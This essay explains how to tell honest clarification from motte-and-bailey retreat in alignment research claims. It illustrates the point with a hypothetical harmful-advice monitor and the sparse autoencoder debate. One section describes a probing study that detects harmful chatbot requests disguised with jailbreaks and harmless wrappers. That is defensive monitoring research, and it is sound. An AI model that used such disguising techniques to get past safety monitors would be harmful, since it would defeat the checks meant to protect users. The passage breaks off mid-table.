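# Telling honest clarification from motte-and-bailey retreat in alignment research claims

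## What narrowing a claim means and when it is called motte-and-bailey

Researchers narrow a claim when they publish one statement about a method and later defend a weaker one. In alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, this often happens shortly after a method fails a test. Critics sometimes call this "motte-and-bailey", after a type of medieval castle.

Suppose a team publishes a paper called *Detecting Harmful Medical Advice Inside a Language Model*. The paper describes a monitor, a small program that takes a language model's activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text) and raises an alarm when the model is about to give a patient dangerous advice. Newspapers describe the monitor as a safeguard for hospitals, and a foundation funds a larger version. Then a second team tests the monitor on 100 harmful answers, and it flags 60. A list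 of alarming words that took an afternoon to write flags 75, with no more false alarms. The first team replies that the monitor was a tool for studying how language models store medical knowledge, and that it works well for that purpose.

The *broad claim* is that the monitor can protect patients. This is the stronger statement that readers, funders or the press took from the original work. The *narrow claim* is that the monitor helps people study medical knowledge in models. This is the weaker statement that the first team defends after the second team's result. The word list is a *baseline*, a simpler or established method that a new one has to beat. The second team has a *negative result*, meaning that the method did not do what people hoped, or did it no better than a baseline. A negative result can be a *refutation* only if someone had claimed what it counts against. This one is a refutation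 in the loose sense that it counts heavily against the broad claim, but it may not settle the matter, since the monitor might do better on another hospital's questions.

None of this shows whether the reply is honest. The team could have sent the same reply whether it had stated the narrow claim on the first page of its paper or only thought of it the night before.

### Shackel's castle

In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), Nicholas Shackel named the suspicious kind of narrowing after the motte-and-bailey castle. The castle had a stone tower on a mound, the motte, surrounded by desirable land, the bailey, with a ditch at its edge. The tower was dark and damp, and its purpose was to keep the land. Defenders could hold the ditch against a small raid. Against a large one, they withdrew to the tower until the attackers gave up, then moved back out. In the analogy, the bailey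 is the position that people want but can defend only lightly, and the motte is the position that they can defend but do not much want.

The philosopher Shackel was writing against postmodernism. One of his main examples is Michel Foucault, who made striking statements about truth and power but also defined "truth" as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. Shackel substitutes this definition for the word "truth" in a passage of Foucault's, and the passage turns into mundane remarks about how institutions handle statements. So if a critic proves that the radical theory of truth is false, Foucault can point to his definition, then go back to using "truth" in its ordinary sense once the criticism stops.

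The same paper gives a smaller example that is closer to how research papers work. Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann called their book *The Social Construction of Reality*, but remarked early in the text that they meant the social construction of belief. Someone who knows only the title will take away the more exciting claim that reality itself is socially constructed, while the qualification in the text can be cited to anyone who objects.

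Shackel's criterion is "systematic vacillation", in which defenders sustain a doctrine by repeatedly moving between exploiting the position they want and retreating from it when pressed. One retreat does not meet that criterion. The team with the monitor has retreated once, from calling it a safeguard to calling it a study tool, and nobody can yet say whether the team will return to the first claim.

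By 2014 bloggers were using the term in disputes about politics and religion, and often called the move a motte-and-bailey *fallacy*. Shackel pointed out that a doctrine cannot be a fallacy, because a doctrine is a body of propositions and a fallacy is an invalid argument. The move also doesn't always involve equivocation, which is using a word in two senses where the reasoning needs one. Foucault's case does depend on a word with two senses, but the team with the monitor can go from "this protects patients" to "this helps us study models" without changing the meaning of any word, because it is asserting a different thing. People commit fallacies when they exploit the doctrine. The crudest such fallacy is to offer the arguments for the motte as if they supported the bailey, for example by arguing that hospitals should install the monitor because it has taught us a good deal about medical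 knowledge in models.

The correction matters because a charge of fallacy applies to a single argument, whereas many people can share a doctrine. Shackel concluded that critics may fairly object when some adherents advance the bailey under cover from others who defend the motte. This makes his idea applicable to a whole research field, but also easy to abuse. The forum post *Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation* illustrates the problem with twelve people who formed their opinions more or less independently. Three argue for the bailey, four for the motte, and five for slight variants of one or the other. To an outsider, they can look like one party that keeps changing its story, although none of them has changed position.

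A second post, *Against accusing people of motte and bailey*, adds a group that does misbehave. Group A has always held a sensible view and has links to prove it, group B has always held a crazy one, and group C asserts the crazy view but falls back on the sensible one when challenged. A member of A can truthfully deny that A does this, even when an accuser correctly shows that C does.

Shackel's answer to this would have to rest on his condition that the people *declare their adherence* to the same doctrine. Using the same technique or working in the same laboratory is far from enough. A charge against "interpretability researchers" in general therefore establishes very little until the accuser identifies who asserted what.

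Critics have also complained, with some justice, that the original account is unclear about what the diagnosis applies to. In one passage Shackel lets a theory qualify merely by having a dull, defensible core surrounded by exciting, weakly defended doctrines. In the next he speaks of vacillation, which is something people do in an argument. A theory can fit the first description without anyone vacillating, because almost any theory under development has a solid centre and a speculative edge, and there is nothing dishonest in that. How defensible a position is also depends on who is defending it, since one researcher may have the data to support a claim that a colleague would have to give up. Finally, calling a position an "exciting falsehood", as Shackel does, assumes that it is false, which is usually what the parties are still arguing about.

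The criterion holds up if it is read as a test of how people behave. People who fall back to a safer claim and stay there have not done what Shackel describes, and neither have people who later return to the stronger claim with new evidence for it. On this reading, Shackel goes too far when he says the diagnosis is "invariably fatal" to a doctrine, because a claim may still be true even if its defenders have dodged criticism of it.

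Randy Allen Harris, a professor of rhetoric who commented on an early paper of Shackel's in 2003, worried that the accuser may also be avoiding the argument, by portraying the opponent unfairly when the two could be debating the disputed claim.

### Related ideas

Scott Alexander's blog brought the term to a much larger audience. His post *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) describes someone who makes a bold, controversial statement. When challenged, they retreat to an obvious one and insist that they meant this all along, then return to the bold one when the argument is over. One of his examples is sellers of quack medicine who promise to cure cancer. When questioned, they say that people need hope and that even a placebo can relieve stress, then go back to promising cures to patients who know less.

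Alexander's idea differs slightly from Shackel's because it describes something a speaker does during an argument, rather than a doctrine that many people can hold. It also includes a claim about the past ("this is what I meant all along"). For a published method, readers can check that claim against what the researchers wrote at the time.

Alexander, crediting a friend, also describes a mirror image of motte-and-bailey that he calls weak-manning. It means attacking a real but unrepresentative version of the opposing view. A critic of the monitor would be weak-manning if they quoted a line from a university press release that the team never saw. The team would then accuse the critic of weak-manning, the critic would accuse the team of motte-and-bailey, and an onlooker would learn little from either accusation. Alexander thinks that if it is even slightly hard to tell which of the two is happening,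 the discussion went wrong several steps earlier, when people began arguing about a vague cloud of ideas instead of a specific proposition.

Maarten Boudry, a philosopher who studies pseudoscience, calls the motte-and-bailey retreat a "deflationary revision" in *Here be Dragons* (2011). Someone defends a theory that looks specific and exciting, then deflates it into something trivial or uninteresting when it runs into trouble. For example, the Jehovah's Witnesses predicted that Christ would return in 1873–74, and when he did not, they argued that he had come as an invisible spirit. Freud traced all neuroses to repressed libido, which he plainly meant sexually, and derided colleagues who softened the point. Faced with the war neuroses of the First World War, he broadened libido to include a general kind of self-love.

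Boudry says a deflationary revision corresponds to the retreat to the motte, which is complete whether or not anyone returns to the old claim. He uses two terms from the philosopher André Kukla to describe the full cycle. In a "switcheroo", someone argues for a weak version of a hypothesis and then pretends to have established a strong one. In a "reverse switcheroo", they put forward the strong version and, once it gets into trouble, pretend they had the weak one in mind all along. By alternating the two, a person can hold an indefensible position for as long as they like.

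Boudry makes another distinction that carries over well to technical claims. An "immunizing strategy" is a protection that advocates bring in from outside to rescue a theory, while an "epistemic defense mechanism" is part of the theory's own structure. If the team with the monitor announces after the test that the monitor was never for hospitals, it is adding a limit from outside. If its original paper had promised only to help people "understand" harmful advice, the protection would have been built in from the start, because that word is loose enough to cover both preventing the advice and studying it. Boudry concedes that the line is hard to draw in practice. Scientists amend theories all the time, an amendment can look respectable early on, and there is often no clear point at which a series of amendments becomes evasion. He draws here on Imre Lakatos's work on how research programmes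 degenerate.

An older, related move is "no true Scotsman", which the philosopher Antony Flew described in 1966. Someone declares that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge and, when shown a Scotsman who does, answers that no *true* Scotsman would. The claim sounds as sweeping as before, but it is now true by definition, because the speaker treats taking sugar as proof that a person is no true Scotsman. Unlike Shackel's motte-and-bailey, which involves two separate positions, this move keeps one claim and removes its factual content. The team would be making this move if it said that a *properly calibrated* monitor catches every harmful answer and then took each miss as proof of poor calibration.

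In a later version of the story, Flew also wrote that the speaker should have withdrawn the claim, perhaps falling back on a weaker one about most or some Scotsmen. Flew treats the weaker claim as acceptable and objects to the pretence that the first one still stands.

### Four outcomes

These ideas overlap, and none of them covers the researcher who really did make the modest claim first. The following working division does, though none of the writers above uses it.

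| Outcome | What the researchers do | How it would look with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Honest clarification | They restate a narrow claim that the original work already made plainly. | On the first page of its paper the team had presented a tool for study and warned hospitals against relying on it. |
| Open concession | They adopt a narrow claim and say that they have given up the broad one. | The team writes that it had hoped for a safeguard, that the word list did better, and that the monitor still helps in studying models. |
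| Silent retreat | They adopt a narrow claim as if nothing had changed, and do not use the broad one again. | The team had promised a safeguard. From now on its papers describe a study tool and never mention the promise. |
| Motte-and-bailey retreat | They defend the narrow claim under criticism and return to the broad one afterwards. | A year later the team applies for money to install the monitor in hospitals, with no new evidence that it protects patients. |

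Researchers can honestly narrow a claim to one they had never made before. People who test their claims find out that some were wrong, and a claim that never narrowed under evidence would be a bad sign. An open concession is honest because the researchers admit the change, so that readers who believed the broad claim, or paid for it, learn that it has been dropped. Their honesty is not evidence for or against the new claim, and the monitor may turn out to be a poor study tool as well.

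A retreat is "silent" when researchers hide the fact that they changed their claim, even if they talk a great deal. For example, a team retreats silently if it promised a safeguard and now loudly insists that it only ever offered a study tool. This is worse than a concession because it leaves a false account of what people believed and why. It is still a lesser charge than motte-and-bailey retreat, because the team no longer relies on the broad claim.

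A silent retreat and a motte-and-bailey retreat look the same on the day of the reply, and only later conduct separates them. An accusation of motte-and-bailey made in the same week as the failed test is therefore nearly always premature, unless the same people have retreated and then returned to the broad claim before. Returning to the broad claim also counts as motte-and-bailey only if the claim rests on the same evidence as before. If the team rebuilds the monitor and it beats the word list in a new test, the team is justified in making the broad claim to the hospitals again.

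### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

One current dispute over narrowed claims concerns the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an interpretability technique. Researchers have questioned its usefulness since simple baselines outperformed it in two large evaluations. *Interpretability* is the attempt to explain, in terms people can follow, what happens inside a trained neural network. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of activations at each layer. Interpretability researchers want to know what information those vectors carry and how the model uses it.

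The older tool for this is the *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one known property. To build a probe for verbs, a researcher collects many words, labels each one as a verb or not, and records the model's activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ for each. Training finds a list of weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$ such that the score $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$ is high for verbs and low for everything else. Logistic regression, the usual method, converts that score into a probability. Probes work well on language models. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) recounts a decade of work showing that properties like a word's part of speech are only a linear transformation away from the model's representation of the word. But the researcher has to know what to look for and needs labelled examples of it.

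Looking at the model's neurons one at a time mostly fails to reveal the unknown properties, because single neurons tend to be *polysemantic*, meaning that each responds to many unrelated concepts. An SAE is meant to avoid this problem by rewriting each activation vector in terms of a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Peng and colleagues explain that this approach is based on the idea that all the text on the internet may span a huge number of concepts, while any one sentence contains only a handful. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls the long list an overcomplete dictionary, meaning that it has more entries than the activation vector has numbers.

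The SAE has two halves. An encoder turns the activation vector into feature values, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from them:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts both halves to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

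$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's activation vector for one token, a list of $D$ numbers.
- $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of $M$ feature values, where $M$ is usually much larger than $D$.
- $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction, the SAE's attempt to reproduce $\mathbf{x}$ from $\mathbf{z}$.
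- $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are tables of weights, and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ are lists of constants. Training sets all four.
- $\mathrm{ReLU}$ replaces every negative number with zero.
- $\lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x} \rVert_2^2$ is the reconstruction error: take the difference at each position, square it, and add up.
- $\lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute feature values, which stands in for how many features are active and how strongly.
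- $\lambda$ is a number that the researcher chooses, and it fixes the price of activity.

A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser but less faithful description, as a toy case shows. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be (3, 4) and its reconstruction (3, 3), so that the error is 1, and let two features be active with values 2 and 3. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5. If a third feature with value 1 would make the reconstruction perfect, switching it on would reduce the loss to 0 + 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, so training favours doing so. With $\lambda = 2$, the loss is 11 without the third feature and 12 with it, so the feature stays off.

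Under the plain penalty, training can halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every feature value and doubling the matching decoder weights. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) prevents this by multiplying each feature value by the length of the feature's column in $W_{\text{dec}}$. Other researchers drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest feature values for each token, setting the rest to zero (a Top-K SAE), or use JumpReLU, which zeroes any value below a threshold. Still others replace the reconstruction error with a measure of how much the language model's output changes when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.

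After training, a feature is only a number with an index. To find out what it stands for, researchers collect the tokens on which it takes large values and look for what they have in common. There are too many features to do this by hand, so they usually have a language model propose a description, then check how well the description predicts the feature's values on other text. In early work on a small one-layer language model, researchers found features for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers.

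Peng and colleagues distinguish a *feature*, which is one of these numbers, from a *concept*, which is a quality that a person can describe in words. They call a feature interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Neither term of the loss involves concepts, so a low loss supports only the claim that an SAE can rebuild a model's activations from a few active features. The claim that the features match human concepts needs separate evidence from the descriptions and their scores. Claiming that the features help people detect or control what a model does requires a comparison with a baseline, which for detection is usually a linear probe.

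## Writing down the broad claim, the failed test and the narrow claim

People who disagree about whether a team has retreated often have different claims in mind. To avoid this, copy out three statements before judging anybody: the broad claim, the result that went against it, and the narrow claim. Each should be something that a person or organisation really said, with the source attached. Then describe all three under the same eight headings. For the medical monitor, the form looks like this:

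| Field | Broad claim | Failed test | Narrow claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | The monitor | The same monitor | The same monitor |
| Task | Protecting patients from dangerous advice | Flagging harmful answers | Studying how models store medical knowledge |
| Comparison | None named | A list of alarming words | None named |
| Models and data | Any hospital's chatbot | 100 harmful answers | Language models in general |
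| Strength of wording | "A safeguard" | 60 flagged, against 75 for the list | "Works well" |
| Speaker | Newspapers | The second team | The first team |
| Audience | Hospitals, funders, the public | Other researchers | Critics of the monitor |
| Date | When the paper came out | Some time later | In reply to the test |

The comparison is important but easy to leave out. "The monitor works" may mean that it beats guessing, that it beats a word list, or that it beats everything else a hospital could install. A test can refute the last of these without refuting the first. The speaker also matters, because newspapers may have promised more than the researchers did. If the newspapers wrote "safeguard" and the team only ever wrote "detecting", the two claims need separate forms.

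Comparing the broad claim with the narrow one shows which field changed. If only the speaker differs, nobody has changed position. If "detects" has become "may help to detect", the claim is the same but weaker. A change of task is more serious, because the new claim needs its own evidence and the old evidence may be irrelevant.

The failed test applies directly to the broad claim if its task, comparison and data all fall within what the claim covers. Otherwise, connecting the two requires an assumption, which also belongs on the form. For the monitor, the assumption would be that a hospital gains nothing from a tool that catches fewer harmful answers than a free word list. This sounds reasonable but could be false, since the monitor may catch answers that the list misses.

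### What Anthropic claimed

The best-known early claims about sparse autoencoders come from two Anthropic papers. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) introduced the method on a small language model, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) quotes two claims that appear in both papers.

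One claim is that SAEs produce interpretable features. In 2023 the researchers added that these features are "effectively invisible in the neuron basis", which compares them with single neurons. The 2024 version, "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", covers more models and includes no comparison. The examples included a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and a more abstract one for sycophantic praise.

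The other claim is that people can use features to *steer* a model, which means changing what it writes by holding a feature at an artificially high or low value. In one demonstration, the researchers held a feature for transit infrastructure at five times its maximum and asked the model for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. The model normally answered "Walk", but with the feature turned up it answered "Walk across the bridge".

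Neither claim includes a number. "Produce interpretable features" is true whether a few thousand features are interpretable or nearly all of them are. The researchers did hedge, writing in 2023 that they did not believe their features were completely monosemantic or that all of them were cleanly interpretable. In 2024 their largest SAE had around 34 million features, and they thought a complete set would be orders of magnitude larger.

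In the sentences that Ronge and colleagues quote, Anthropic's researchers also do not claim that features detect anything better than a linear probe does or steer a model better than a written instruction does. Most of the negative results concern those comparisons.

### Detecting known properties

Researchers cannot directly check whether an SAE has found the right concepts inside a language model, because nobody has a list of the correct ones. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported on an indirect check. They reasoned that SAEs, if they are a real advance, should help with some task that people can describe without mentioning interpretability. They chose the task of recognising when a user asks a chatbot for something harmful.

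They expected SAEs to have an advantage on *out-of-distribution* data, which differ in kind from the training data. A *dense* probe, a linear probe on the whole activation vector, can pick up any pattern that happens to separate the training examples. A probe limited to a few readable SAE features should have fewer such patterns to pick up.

For training, the team took harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. They added *jailbreaks*, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, to some of the harmful requests. To disguise some of the harmless ones, they wrapped harmful-looking text in harmless instructions, such as a request to count its words. The out-of-distribution set came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and wrappers. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 out-of-distribution.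 The probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

The dense probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 out of distribution. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features could, and it also handled new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse out of distribution, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed about half of the gap to the dense probe.

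In their detailed results, Smith and colleagues write that probes with five or more features largely closed that gap, although a small one generally remained. The best single feature from the further-trained SAEs also came close in some cases.

The team ran a different check that did not restrict the probe to a few features. They trained one linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations and another on the original activations. The two performed almost equally well on familiar data. Out of distribution, the probe on the reconstruction did worse by 0.048, or by 0.039 when the SAE was trained further. The SAEs had therefore discarded some information that mattered for unfamiliar prompts.

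SAEs were useful in preparing the experiment. The team looked at which SAE features separated the two training datasets and noticed that only the harmless one contained questions, so a probe could have told the datasets apart by question marks alone. They cleaned up differences of this kind before comparing the probes, which presumably helped the dense probe too.

A single task may suit SAEs badly. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, asked the same question about 113 classification tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to telling human writing from ChatGPT's. They tested whether a researcher who already has five standard methods would benefit from adding SAE probes. For each task, the researcher picks the method that does best on validation data, then scores it on separate test data.

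With plenty of balanced training data, the researcher would have picked the SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance would have fallen slightly. Adding an option can lower test performance because a method sometimes does best on the validation data by luck.

Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder, since they thought readable features would help most when good data are scarce. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions. On eight tasks with changed test prompts, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression. In one of these tasks, which involved recognising the phrase "living room", a single feature scored 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 on their French translations,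 because it barely responded to the phrase in other languages.

They also revisited a claim that did name a baseline. In October 2024, researchers at Anthropic had reported that SAE features slightly outperformed baselines as classifiers on a task about biology-related misuse. Their SAE classifier used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Their baseline did the same with each position in the activation vector. This is a weak baseline because a single position is unlikely to mean anything in particular.

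Kantamneni and colleagues varied this comparison. When SAE probes used only the last token, they beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the probes used each feature's highest value across the prompt, while the baselines still used only the last token, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% against a better baseline that learned how much weight to give each token. So more than half of the apparent advantage came from the choice of baseline. The researchers had no access to Anthropic's dataset, so the original result may still hold there.

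Gallifant and colleagues (2025) had also reported success with SAE classifiers, on safety-related data and against weak baselines that used only the last token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, accepts that baselines matter but warns against attributing the whole disagreement to them. Too many fields on the form changed at once to support that conclusion without repeating the comparison with the same model, data, classifier and way of choosing features.

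### Steering, and newer tests from 2026

For steering, the main negative result is *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues with the subtitle "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, explain how it works. The steered model has to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in a given concept, such as baseball. Another language model then gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency ($f$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for including the concept ($c$), and the overall rating is the harmonic mean:

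$$\text{rating} = \frac{3}{1/f + 1/i + 1/c}$$

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets a rating of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the rating 0. A model therefore cannot make up for gibberish by mentioning baseball often. Wu and colleagues found that telling the model to include the concept worked much better than turning up an SAE feature.

This result counts against the idea that SAEs are a good practical way to control models. It does not contradict Anthropic's weaker claim, since features can steer a model even if written instructions do it better. Jørgensen and Hansen call the comparison somewhat unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. That objection is odd if the purpose is to control a model, since a user would want whatever works best.

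Their own paper is a partial rebuttal. AxBench had relied on the automatic feature descriptions in Neuronpedia, a public database. Jørgensen and Hansen instead took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums and matched SAE features with the tags that users had given the posts. They also chose a steering strength for each feature separately, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all. On several forums, SAE steering then came close to LoRA, a low-compute fine-tuning method that AxBench used as a reference. According to the paper's subtitle, SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines", but SAE steering still did worse than prompting, the simplest baseline.

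The method here has changed from SAEs with automatic descriptions to SAEs with human labels. This is a fair way to find out what the features contain, but it gives up part of the appeal of SAEs, which was that they needed no labeling. The concepts changed too. Prompting also scored higher than in AxBench, possibly because forum tags are simpler, so easier concepts may explain some of the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen answer that the gap between SAE steering and prompting had mostly closed on the concept score alone.

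Ronge and colleagues tested Anthropic's two claims on another model, Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer. They first reproduced the basic results. A coffee feature responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Turning it up changed the continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

The researchers then looked for failures and found them easily. Another feature had the automatic description "references to coffee" but responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When they turned it down, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with a casket instead of a coffin. A feature that was supposedly about climate change was active on more than 96% of tokens. Turning the tennis feature up slightly changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the researchers had to double the setting to get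 tennis.

Ronge and colleagues chose these examples themselves and say that they lacked the resources for a representative sample, so the examples don't show what share of features is bad. They are evidence against relying on feature descriptions in general, for instance in a safety system, but not against the modest reading of Anthropic's claims, that some features are interpretable and can steer the model, which the same paper confirms. Anthropic's largest SAE also had about a thousand times as many features as one of the SAEs that Ronge and colleagues studied, and it was trained on a model that outsiders cannot inspect. Applying the result to Anthropic's work therefore means assuming that similar features turn up in different models, and Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this.

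Other 2026 results favour SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports on matching items across formal languages by their SAE features. Between Lean 4 and three other languages for computer-checked proofs, SAE features beat dense representations by 0.034 to 0.303 and plain text strings by 0.152 to 0.172. Across seven programming languages, SAE features ranged from 0.058 worse than dense representations to 0.007 better, and string matching beat them in every language. The broad claim "SAEs beat the baselines at matching" is therefore true only of the proof languages.

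### What Nanda and Marks disagree about

People can accept all these numbers and still disagree about what they refute. Neel Nanda, who worked on both the DeepMind study and the one with 113 tasks, gave his account in an exchange on X. He said that the initial hopes for SAEs had been very ambitious and had three parts:

- SAEs would find *unknown unknowns*, things in a model that nobody had thought to look for.
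- They would represent these things crisply, so that a feature matches a concept.
- Ideally, they would give a complete decomposition, leaving out nothing that the model represents.

Nanda thought finding unknown unknowns was still promising, though a weaker claim on its own. He said his team had tested the other two.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had earlier helped remove a gender bias from a classifier using SAE features, replied that probing with a few features tests neither of them. He argued that even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, with nothing missing, a probe on a few of those features might still generalise no better than a dense probe. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs.

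For example, suppose a perfect SAE has separate features for weapons, violence, asking how to do something, and a hundred other things. Whether a request counts as harmful may depend on thirty of these features together, and on where the people who labelled the data set the threshold. A probe with five features would then miss part of the concept even though the SAE worked as intended, while a dense probe could learn the whole mixture from the labels.

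The other side also took Marks's explanation seriously. Smith and colleagues had already written that harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few basic concepts, and they had become much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat linear probes out of distribution. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly list as a limitation that even a model's "true" features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

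Nanda answered that he had never relied on the probing alone. SAEs had also failed at several other tasks, their known faults were increasing, and their few successes seemed niche or contrived. The DeepMind team had also speculated on these grounds that the field was over-invested in SAEs. Nanda added that harmful intent is something people need to detect. He would have been content if SAE probes had done only slightly worse than the best method, but to him a clear gap meant that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. He reasoned that either harmful intent is not a real concept in the model or the SAEs were poor.

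Marks agreed that some of this counts against SAEs in particular, such as poor reconstruction, at least for people who had expected better. But when an SAE loses to an obvious baseline that involves no interpretability, including linear probes used only as classifiers, he thinks the lesson is nearly always that interpretability as a whole is less necessary than people believed. His reply therefore counts these losses against the whole field instead of SAEs in particular, which doesn't make them less damaging or give him a comfortable position to retreat to.

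Another reader, commenting in the same thread as Marks, suggested that an SAE might lose points on the test for being accurate. The model's concept of harm may overlap heavily with the human one but differ in borderline cases, so an SAE that captured it faithfully would disagree with some human labels. This reader proposed using SAE features to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would change the task field from matching human labels to predicting the model's behaviour, which is closer to what interpretability is for.

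### Filling in the form when people disagree

With Nanda's version of the broad claim, the form for the DeepMind test looks like this:

| Field | Broad claim | Failed test | Narrow claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | SAEs | Probes on a few SAE features | SAEs |
| Task | Representing a model's concepts crisply and completely | Detecting harmful requests | Finding unknown unknowns |
| Comparison | None named | A dense linear probe | None named |
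| Models and data | Language models in general | Gemma 2 9B, 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts | Language models in general |
| Strength of wording | "Very ambitious" hopes | Distinctly worse than a nearly perfect probe | "Promising" |
| Speaker | Nanda, on what researchers had hoped | Smith and colleagues, including Nanda | Nanda |
| Audience | Other researchers | Other researchers | Other researchers |
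| Date | After the test, about earlier hopes | March 2025 | After the test |

The test involves a different task from the broad claim, so the form needs an assumption that connects the two. It might read: "If SAEs represented a model's concepts crisply and completely, a probe on a few features would generalise about as well as a dense probe." Nanda accepts something like this, but Marks does not. Most of their dispute about the probing experiments is about this assumption, which does not appear in the passages quoted above from the two Anthropic papers.

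Some invented numbers show how much depends on it. Take a reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that SAEs give a crisp and complete decomposition. This reader believes that a gap like the one DeepMind found would appear 10% of the time if they do, and 80% of the time if they do not. After seeing the gap, the reader should lower the 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 11\%.$$

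A reader who sides with Marks might say 60% instead of 10%, because even a perfect SAE could easily produce such a gap. The same calculation then gives about 43%. Both readers have read the experiment correctly, but the result is a refutation for the one who ends at 11% and only weak evidence against the claim for the one who ends at 43%.

When this happens, it helps to write down who accepts the assumption, then look for a test that doesn't need it. DeepMind's probe on the reconstructed activations comes closer to such a test, because a complete decomposition should not lose information that a linear probe can use. The loss of 0.048 is evidence against completeness whether or not a few features ought to be enough, but only for the SAEs the team tested. A better SAE might lose less.

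Marks also described a probing test he would consider fair, in which people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones a probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale, with a language model in place of a person. They took the eight features that mattered most to a probe, had the language model rank their descriptions by relevance, and dropped the less relevant ones. On two of three tasks, performance on changed prompts rose by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the probes' losses when the prompts changed, so irrelevant features were probably not the main problem.

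If the disagreement remains, it is best to keep both versions of the form and judge each person by the claim they made. Marks accepts that many researchers saw SAEs as a step towards an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes, and that these researchers probably have a lot to reconsider. He says he never hoped for that himself, and cites dated statements to show it. An accuser who groups him with those researchers would be charging him with abandoning someone else's claim. It would be equally wrong to accuse Anthropic of having promised a complete decomposition, at least on the strength of its 2024 paper, in which its researchers said they were orders of magnitude away from one.

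The comparison field for the narrow claim is still empty. "Finding unknown unknowns" is a different task from detection, a change Peng and colleagues later defended at length, and it needs a baseline just as much. There is some reason to expect that baseline to be strong. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature to discover that many sentences in a standard grammar dataset were mislabeled, but later found that ordinary logistic regression also revealed the problem.

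## Finding out whether the narrow claim came before the refutation

The date in the last row of the form shows whether "that is all we ever claimed" is true. For the medical monitor, that depends on whether the team had called it a study tool before anyone tested it.

First fix a cutoff, the earliest date by which the team could have known about the problem. This is often well before the critical paper came out, because critics tend to send drafts to the people they criticise, and because someone may have raised the same objection months earlier on a forum. Then look for the narrow claim before that date, in roughly this order:

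1. **The first version of the paper.** The preprint server arXiv keeps every version with its date, so anyone can compare the first with the latest. A caution that first appears in version three is only as old as version three.
2. **Archived web pages.** A laboratory can edit its blog without telling anyone, but the Internet Archive may have a copy of the earlier text.
3. **Companion posts, threads and recorded talks.** Researchers are often franker in these than in the paper.
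4. **Peer reviews and the authors' replies.** Some conferences publish both, with dates.
5. **Private messages that somebody discloses later.**

It helps to check the same places for the broad claim. If the team wrote "study tool" in a footnote and said "safeguard" in a talk the same week, it made both claims, and quoting only the footnote would be misleading. It also helps to record where you looked and found nothing, because another reader may know of a talk you missed.

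### How much an early statement proves

| Earliest trace of the narrow claim | Support for "we said so all along" |
|---|---|
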